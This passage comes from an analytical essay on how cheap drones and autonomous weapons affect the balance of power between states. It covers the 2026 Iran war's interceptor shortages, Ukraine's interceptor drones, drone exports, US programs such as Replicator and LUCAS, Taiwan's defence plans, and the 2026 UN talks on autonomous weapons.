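The United Arab Emirates (UAE) took the largest share. Its defense ministry said it had detected 1,422 drones by March 8 and intercepted 1,342 of them, or 94 percent, according to the radio station Hit 96.7. By May 4, the country's defenses had engaged 2,260 drones and 549 ballistic missiles, according to *UAE air defence systems engage 12 ballistic missiles* (2026), from the state news agency WAM. Park writes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that some Gulf states reported interception rates of 80 to 90 percent, which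 the United States had not verified. Cicurel puts the rate for the whole region above 90 percent.

The forces attacking Iran also targeted its drones and missiles before launch. CSIS reports that Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. After a week, drone launches had fallen by 83 percent and missile launches by 90 percent. A state with a strong air force can avoid a bad cost-exchange ratio by bombing launchers, stockpiles and factories, but few small states have that option.

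Iran's drones scored more than 180 hits, about twice as many as its ballistic missiles. They did more damage to more places chiefly because Iran launched so many. In Cicurel's study, about 5 percent of the drones hit something, compared with about 6 percent of the missiles, although Cicurel concludes that drones got past the defenses at a higher rate.

Drones also did not cause most of the shortage of interceptors, although commentators often discuss the two together. American and Gulf crews generally kept their Patriots for ballistic and cruise missiles, but Boot moves straight from the 1,700 Patriots to the folly of using them on $35,000 drones. An Iranian ballistic missile costs anywhere from the low hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, so its price is much closer to a Patriot's than a drone's is. The shortage is evidence of what a large missile force can do, and Iran spent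 decades building one.

By late July, American forces had used nearly two-thirds of their Patriot interceptors and had about 800 left, according to an analysis reported by Korte (2026) in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes. A month later, an American defense official called the shortage of interceptors in Europe "beyond critical" in an Associated Press story carried by Arab News (*US Patriot missile stocks in Europe are 'beyond critical'*, 2026). Reuters reported that Ukraine was urgently seeking more Patriots just as the Gulf and the United States had run theirs down. *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, cites a July 25 New York Times report that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate the war partly because of the shortage. If that is right, a middle power's missiles and drones limited what a great power was willing to do.

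Small states ran short of interceptors sooner. Cicurel estimated in March that Bahrain had used 87 percent of its Patriot missiles, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent, and Qatar about 40 percent. These rough estimates depend on guesses about prewar stocks, but they show an effect of cheap precision weapons that the equalizer view tends to overlook. Iran could not stop the American bombing, but it could strike its small neighbors every day, and they had to turn to Washington for more interceptors.

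Washington responded by requesting $95 billion for munitions in the next defense budget and $21 billion more in a war supplement, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Together, the requests are almost fifteen times Iran's military spending in 2024. Yet CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot stocks will take three years or more to recover, and a war with China could come sooner.

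### What Iran gained and lost

Iran's most important success was at sea. By late March, 14 of the 26 known projectiles fired at ships in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz had hit. Traffic through the strait, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil, nearly stopped, and the price of crude passed $100 a barrel. Iran also damaged American radars and bases, and one drone attack killed six American service members. Iran's government survived and kept its stockpile of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium.

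Iran's drones did not protect its leaders, air defenses or missile launchers. American and Israeli forces hit about 13,000 targets in Iran in the first month. Park judged in July that Iranian attacks had failed to reduce American and allied operations, despite causing casualties and heavy damage to bases. Most of Iran's gains came from its ability to damage shipping and oil facilities near its coast. A state that had no strait to close could buy the same drones and gain much less from them.

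The fighting largely stopped under a ceasefire in April but had resumed by July, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, and talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The United States was blockading Iran's ports. It had also guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on December 4, while Iran insisted on seven conditions for reopening the strait and tankers kept coming under attack. Neither side had forced the other to give in. Iran's leaders seem to have concluded that they need longer-range weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *How war has shifted Iran's missile ambitions beyond the Middle East* (2026).

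Very little of Iran's campaign required autonomy, since people chose the Shaheds' targets and piloted the FPV and fiber-optic drones that Iran also used. The war is therefore better evidence about the effects of cheap precision weapons and geography than about the effects of autonomy.

### Interceptor drones

Defenders now have a cheap weapon too, the interceptor drone. Ukraine says it built more than 100,000 of them in 2025. In January 2026 its forces shot down a record 1,704 Shaheds, 70 percent of them with interceptor drones, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026).

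The United States and Gulf states then repeatedly asked Ukraine for the drones, even though Kyiv had banned weapons exports after Russia's invasion (Kullab and Arhirova, 2026, *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests*). By late March, Ukraine had sent 228 specialists to five Middle Eastern countries, and Gulf states later signed agreements for its technology. The United States is much richer than Ukraine but had not yet used that wealth to field drones in large numbers. Boot notes that it fielded only 16,000 drones of all kinds in 2026, a year in which Ukraine planned to build seven million.

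People steer most of these interceptors. Pilots guide typical Ukrainian models with video goggles or from a ground station (Foreign Policy Research Institute [FPRI], 2026). A venture led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt developed the Merops, which uses terminal guidance: once a pilot has brought it within sight of the target, it carries out the attack by itself. Each one costs about $15,000, so the 10,000 that the United States sent to the Middle East would cost about as much as 38 Patriots. In this war, the defending side made the clearest use of autonomy in a cheap drone.

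Defending against a Shahed costs more than the $2,500 drone, however, because someone has to detect the Shahed and send a crew to intercept it. CSIS stresses that Ukraine relies on trained units, networks of radar and acoustic sensors, and software that combines the sensors' data. Ukraine built this system over years of nightly raids.

Russia has adapted by launching jet-powered drones that reach 650 kilometers an hour, about twice the speed of the typical interceptors FPRI describes. In one week in late November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of the jets and neutralized 91 percent of other Russian drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jets got away, compared with roughly 70 of the others. A week later, Ukraine's commander in chief put the rate for jets at 80 percent and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert,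 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). A Ukrainian member of parliament said that engineers can design an interceptor to match the jets, but that making it cheaply in large numbers is hard (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*). The favorable ratio at the bottom of the table may therefore not last.

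### Who sells drones, and what buyers depend on

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) argued that the drones of the day would matter for killing suspected terrorists and for repression by autocrats, but would have little effect on wars between states. They were largely right about those drones, which were slow and easy for air defenses to shoot down. Cheap one-way drones in large numbers were a different weapon, and Horowitz has since become the best-known advocate of their importance.

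Only three states had armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann counted 18 more that acquired them between 2011 and 2019, 11 of which bought from China. The United States had refused to sell to several of these buyers. Such counts are now much less useful because an army can arm a hobby drone without appearing in any register of arms sales.

The leading exporter has changed as well. By SIPRI's count, Israel supplied about 60 percent of all drones exported between 1985 and 2014, most of them for surveillance. CNAS counted only sales of armed drones since 2018 and put Turkey's share at 65 percent, China's at 26 percent and America's at 8 percent. Because the two counts cover different types of drones and different periods, they do not show how far Israel's share has fallen. Iran's share is hard to estimate because much of what it supplies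 goes to armed groups or moves in secret. Israel, Turkey and Iran, three of the four main sellers outside the United States, are middle powers, and they gain money and influence whether or not their customers win.

Buyers can strike precisely without decades of development, but they depend on a supplier that can refuse or delay delivery. Half of each year's Patriot production goes to America's allies and partners, and when the war with Iran depleted American stocks, Switzerland learned that its order might be late. Countries that sell drones can also depend on foreign suppliers. In 2021 Canada canceled export permits for the cameras in Turkey's TB2 drone because Azerbaijan had used the cameras in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Turkey had to switch to a camera of its own.

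Drone suppliers can also become customers. CSIS describes debris found in the UAE in March that appears to come from a Geran-2, the Russian version of Iran's Shahed. Serial markings pointed to a plant in Izhevsk, and the drone carried a Russian navigation system that resists jamming. If the identification is correct, Iran was receiving improved copies of a weapon it had sold to Russia a few years earlier.

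Cheap drones depend most heavily on China. Factories in both Russia and Ukraine have relied on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and since September 2023 China has required licenses to export some drones and parts. Rich countries also depend on Chinese parts. When China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, in October 2024, the company had to ration batteries to one per drone. A small state that assembles its own FPV drones does not need an arms exporter to supply them, but it may instead depend on a great power's component makers.

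### Armed groups

Low prices alone do not seem to change the balance of power. If they did, armed groups without a state behind them should have gained the most. The Islamic State, an early user of armed drones, dropped explosives from small commercial models during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that on one day some 70 of them nearly halted the Iraqi advance. The group still lost the city in July 2017.

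Mexican cartels, which have no state sponsor, also buy commercial drones. Mexico's defense ministry counted 260 attacks with drone-dropped bombs in roughly the first eight months of 2023, more than in all of 2022. It also counted 42 people wounded. The attacks have driven villagers from their homes and made some rural areas more dangerous for soldiers, but the drones give the cartels far less capability than an air force would.

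The Houthis have had far more effect than the cartels. Iran gave them designs, parts and training, and from November 2023 they attacked more than 100 merchant ships and sank four, using missiles and explosive boats as well as drones. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half. The Houthis also hold territory beside a narrow shipping lane, an advantage that no cartel has. This comparison suggests that a sponsor and a good location matter more than low drone prices.

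None of the three groups needed much autonomy. Pilots flew the small drones of the Islamic State and the cartels, and the Houthis' long-range drones mostly followed routes set before launch. Because such groups have fewer trained pilots than states, software that finds targets by itself might help them more, but that can't be confirmed from their record so far.

### From prices to outcomes

Sales records do not show whether a buyer has the crews, jammers and intelligence to use a drone, which decided whether the TB2 succeeded or failed in Libya. Prices are also an incomplete guide to results. No cost-exchange ratio would have predicted both outcomes in the Gulf, where defenders stopped more than 90 percent of what Iran fired, but Iran still closed the strait because shipowners could not accept the remaining risk.

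Prices are even less informative about autonomy. A Merops costs six times as much as a Sting, but the two have different makers and airframes, so the gap does not measure the price of the software. Once a targeting program is written, another copy costs almost nothing. The price of a drone also does not show the cost of making the program work reliably against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

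## What governments plan and what they say at the UN weapons talks

Military budgets and negotiating positions are evidence of which states expect to gain from autonomous weapons, though not of whether those states are right. This evidence is useful because armies have done little fighting with these weapons. In November 2026, activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not widely used.

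### Replicator and LUCAS

The United States announced Replicator in August 2023, promising to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said they would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The US military is the world's richest, but it expected to be outnumbered in a war off the Chinese coast, so it chose a weapon that analysts usually recommend to weak states.

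Replicator had about $1 billion for its first two years. When the deadline passed in August 2025, it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group inside Special Operations Command. An Army-led task force took over Replicator 2, a follow-up program to protect bases from small drones.

American ambitions kept growing anyway. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the United States vows to dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026, including large aircraft and ships as well as cheap drones, which is 1.7 times Iran's entire military spending in 2024. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027, although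 pilots still fly most such drones.

The LUCAS drone program went more smoothly. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, modeled the drone on Iran's Shahed-136, and American forces fielded it within about 18 months. They first used it in combat in 2026, against Iran. It costs about $35,000, roughly the same as the Shahed. US Central Command says LUCAS is designed to operate autonomously, but like the Shahed, it works mainly as a cheap cruise missile against targets that people have chosen.

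At that price, Replicator's $1 billion would have bought more than 28,000 drones, so a lack of money does not explain the shortfall. LUCAS was one simple design with a proven use. Replicator involved several kinds of aircraft and boats, plus software to make them work together, so it required much more of what Horowitz calls adoption capacity. LUCAS also shows that a cheap design, unlike a stealth fighter, gives its inventor only a brief advantage.

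### What slows a rich military down

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, sorted the obstacles into eight kinds, drawing on interviews and his own service as an Army aviation officer. Some are technical. The best object-detection software performs about 30 percent worse on a computer small enough for a drone to carry than in the lab. Extra sensors would help a drone navigate without GPS, but they add too much weight and cost for an expendable drone.

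Other barriers are organizational. The Army took from 2013 to 2025 to settle on the final version of a new fitness test, and Steckler expects changing how it fights to be harder still. He thinks a total war with China would remove most of these barriers, but not the industrial ones. Building autonomous drones in very large numbers would require substitutes for Chinese parts, and those substitutes do not yet exist.

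Small states can already buy some of the technology. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian startup, sells a guidance module for $300 per drone. American wealth has made more difference at headquarters, through Maven, a targeting system that analyzes images and other intelligence. An official said the number of targets handled each day rose from fewer than 100 to 1,000 with image recognition, then to 5,000 after Anthropic's language model Claude was added to Maven. Yet Steckler points out that faster targeting did not bring the United States strategic success in Iran.

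### Taiwan's "hellscape"

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, told The Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape." He aimed to make an invasion force miserable for a month to give other American forces time to arrive. Taiwan also has reasons to like the idea, since it can't match China's navy ship for ship and has watched Ukraine fight a larger enemy with drones.

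The strait is about 80 miles wide at its narrowest, and an invasion fleet would spend hours crossing it in the open. Explosive boats and one-way attack drones could hit the ships, and FPV drones could then attack landing craft near the shore and soldiers on the beach. If the drones sank enough transports early on, the troops already ashore would run short of ammunition and reinforcements, even if the rest of the fleet survived.

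Autonomy would matter more here than it has in Ukraine. Chinese jamming could cut the links to drones far out at sea, where fiber-optic cables would be too short to help. A drone that lost its link would have to find a moving ship on its own. That still seems difficult. The head of strategy at Blue Water Autonomy, an American builder of uncrewed ships, told Steckler that such vessels can't yet spot whales or dolphins as well as people can.

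Taiwan also has few drones. DSET, a research institute in Taipei, estimated that the island's companies made 8,000 to 10,000 in 2024. The government's target is 180,000 a year by 2028. At Ukraine's 2025 rate of use, which Molloy put at somewhat more than 200,000 a month, Taiwan's 2024 output would have lasted about a day and a half. A full year's output at the 2028 target would last about the month that Paparo wants. A war over Taiwan would differ in many ways from the war in Ukraine, but the comparison gives an idea of how large a stockpile Taiwan would need.

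Taiwan would have to stockpile drones in advance because China could blockade the island, whereas Ukraine receives supplies overland. Stored drones also go out of date as the enemy changes its jamming. In *Swarms over the Strait*, a CNAS study, Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell (2024) warned that many drones that work in Ukraine lack the range for a war in the Pacific. Ships are also harder to destroy than trucks, and China could bomb launch sites before its fleet sailed.

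China would use drones too. It makes some 70 percent of the world's commercial drones, according to The Cipher Brief, and Michael Raska, a military specialist in Singapore, told the outlet that uncrewed systems would drive much of an invasion. China's defenses against drones looked weaker, stopping only 40 percent of incoming aircraft in a 2024 exercise, far below the rates that Gulf states later reported against Iran. But Beijing issued 205 procurement notices for counter-drone equipment that year, up from 87 in 2022. The hellscape may work best in the next few years, but Taiwan may not have enough drones to create it by then.

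### What Chinese officers expect from AI

Chinese military writers describe "intelligentized warfare," a stage of war in which AI matters as much as computer networks do now. China's 2019 defense white paper said this kind of war was on the horizon. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) described how Chinese strategists expected machines to speed up combat until people could no longer follow it. People would then set the goals and supervise, while machines did more of the fighting and deciding.

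Many of these authors see a chance to overtake the United States instead of catching up weapon by weapon, much as newer naval powers overtook Britain with the aircraft carrier. In 2025 the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called drone innovation vital for "gaining an early edge in intelligent warfare," The Cipher Brief reported.

Since 2015, leaders of China's military have complained of the "five incapables," meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Software that advises commanders appeals to such a force, but officers who can't judge a situation may also fail to notice when the software is wrong. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick found that Chinese defense experts doubted whether the armed forces had the data, sensors and networks that their plans required. Some also feared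 that AI would make a crisis with the United States harder to control.

### The Global South's objections

Delegates from poorer countries did not at first see autonomous weapons as their problem. One participant interviewed for *Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode 2019) recalled that they had regarded the subject as science fiction. Others doubted that talks would help because they thought powerful countries do as they like with weapons. Pakistan, however, spoke up early, partly because of the drone strikes on its territory.

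By 2019, 28 states wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, nearly all of them from the Global South. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, had called for one in 2017, arguing among other things that the weapons would lower the threshold for using force. In a 2018 statement, the African Group made a mainly moral argument, calling it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to give machines the power to decide who lives.

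The claim that autonomy deepens inequality between states is surprisingly rare in these texts. Palestinian delegates made it most directly when they warned that AI weapons were likely "to be tested on populations of the Global South." But Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, found only one working paper at that year's Geneva sessions that mentioned the digital divide, and six of its ten sponsors were rich northern countries. In regional declarations, Latin American, Caribbean and West African states have committed themselves to new law. These declarations make it awkward for a government to change sides later, but they contain little about the balance of power.

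### Pakistan's argument

Pakistan has explained more fully than most states why it expects autonomous weapons to cause wars. Its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) argues that a state fighting with such weapons would lose few or no soldiers, so its leaders would have less reason to avoid war and might be tempted to strike first. The state under attack would retaliate, perhaps on another front, and in a crisis the reprisals could escalate beyond either side's control. Pakistan added that states attacked with these weapons might break the laws of war to make up for their disadvantage.

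The 2023 proposal did not mention nuclear weapons. In a 2025 submission to the UN, Pakistan argued that fully autonomous weapons would make a war between nuclear-armed states harder to limit. AI surveillance might also give a government false confidence that it could destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike. The obvious rival is India, though neither text names one. India has nuclear weapons and spent about eight times as much as Pakistan on its military in 2024, according to SIPRI.

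Pakistan warned that without rules, states would have to defend themselves "with the capabilities at their disposal," and that an arms race would probably follow. According to Hoppenbrouwers, it was already setting aside money for military AI. Pakistan wants rules that bind India, but if it can't get them, it intends to keep up with India.

### Do fewer casualties make war more likely?

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make a scholarly version of the argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They reason that soldiers' deaths create opposition to war at home, so leaders who can send machines instead will face less of it. They therefore expect more small wars, some of which could draw in other powers and grow. Fairly simple weapons would be enough for this to happen, without AI more intelligent than people.

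The wars of 2022 to 2026 offer mixed support for this argument. Russia invaded Ukraine with a conventional army and kept fighting through enormous losses, so the prospect of a war without casualties can't have persuaded it to invade. Drones have not made that war bloodless, because both sides have them. The argument therefore applies mainly when one side has the weapons and the other can't strike back.

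The American attack on Iran fits it better, since the United States fought mostly from the air and lost few people compared with a ground invasion. But the attack relied on crewed aircraft and missiles as well as drones. Air power had let the United States fight wars with few American deaths well before engineers built autonomous weapons, as in NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo.

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both used drones heavily. Indian officials said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 in a single night. Drones may have made escalation easier by letting each side strike without risking pilots, and the fighting grew to include attacks on air bases before a ceasefire, much as Pakistan had feared. But the crisis began with a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, India opened its campaign with missiles and crewed jets, and people chose most of the targets.

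### Rivalries and the split in the Global South

India says existing law is sufficient, and it already uses AI to run drone swarms. Turkey, whose drone exports have brought it money and influence, also opposes new law. China says it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would exclude those likely to reach a battlefield. Under the definition it gave in 2018, a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch. This lets China side with smaller states in debates without giving up anything it is building.

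Hoppenbrouwers concludes that a country's position depends more on its rivals than on whether it belongs to the Global South. Brazil and Mexico, far from the likely battlefields, favor strict rules, while states near conflicts tend to want the weapons. An early vote supports this. In November 2023, 164 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee. India and Russia were among the five that voted against it, and China, Turkey, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the eight that abstained.

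Pakistan complicates the pattern because it is close to a dangerous rival but wants binding rules. This may be because it is the weaker side. Turkey and Israel have strong arms industries and more to gain from avoiding such rules, while Pakistan would have to spend heavily just to stay level with India. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of having a rival from that of having an arms industry. Under either explanation, the middle powers that make drones seem to expect to benefit from them.

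### The 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what should follow twelve years of talks. The number of states willing to negotiate from an existing draft had risen from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recorded. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, with a draft treaty due in 2027. Peru's ambassador then suggested taking until 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

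*'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the CCW works by consensus, any one member could block the majority. Magnus Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, describes how the draft changed on the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At around two in the morning, states were considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions were gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" because of Russian objections.

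The final text gives states two years to draft an instrument by consensus and leaves open whether it will be legally binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, told reporters the process should settle which weapons international law forbids and which it regulates. Brazil's ambassador was less satisfied, saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, according to the ABC News report.

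The great powers that build autonomous weapons fought hardest against limits on them, and most of the states asking for limits could not build advanced versions themselves. If small states generally saw these weapons as their best protection against strong neighbors, more would probably defend the right to own them.

### Bargaining positions and budgets

However, votes are a weak guide to what governments believe. A country with no plans to buy autonomous weapons gives up nothing by supporting a ban and may win goodwill. Opposition is also ambiguous, since the United States might resist a treaty because it expects to lead in the technology or because it fears that Russia and China would sign and then cheat. Delegates also choose arguments that will persuade others, so a government worried about a richer rival may speak mainly of protecting civilians.

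Spending is usually better evidence of a government's plans than its strategy documents, because money spent on drones can't be used for something else. By that measure, the United States was more cautious than its documents suggest. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, a little over 1 percent of a defense request of about $1 trillion, and the requested money might not produce working weapons.
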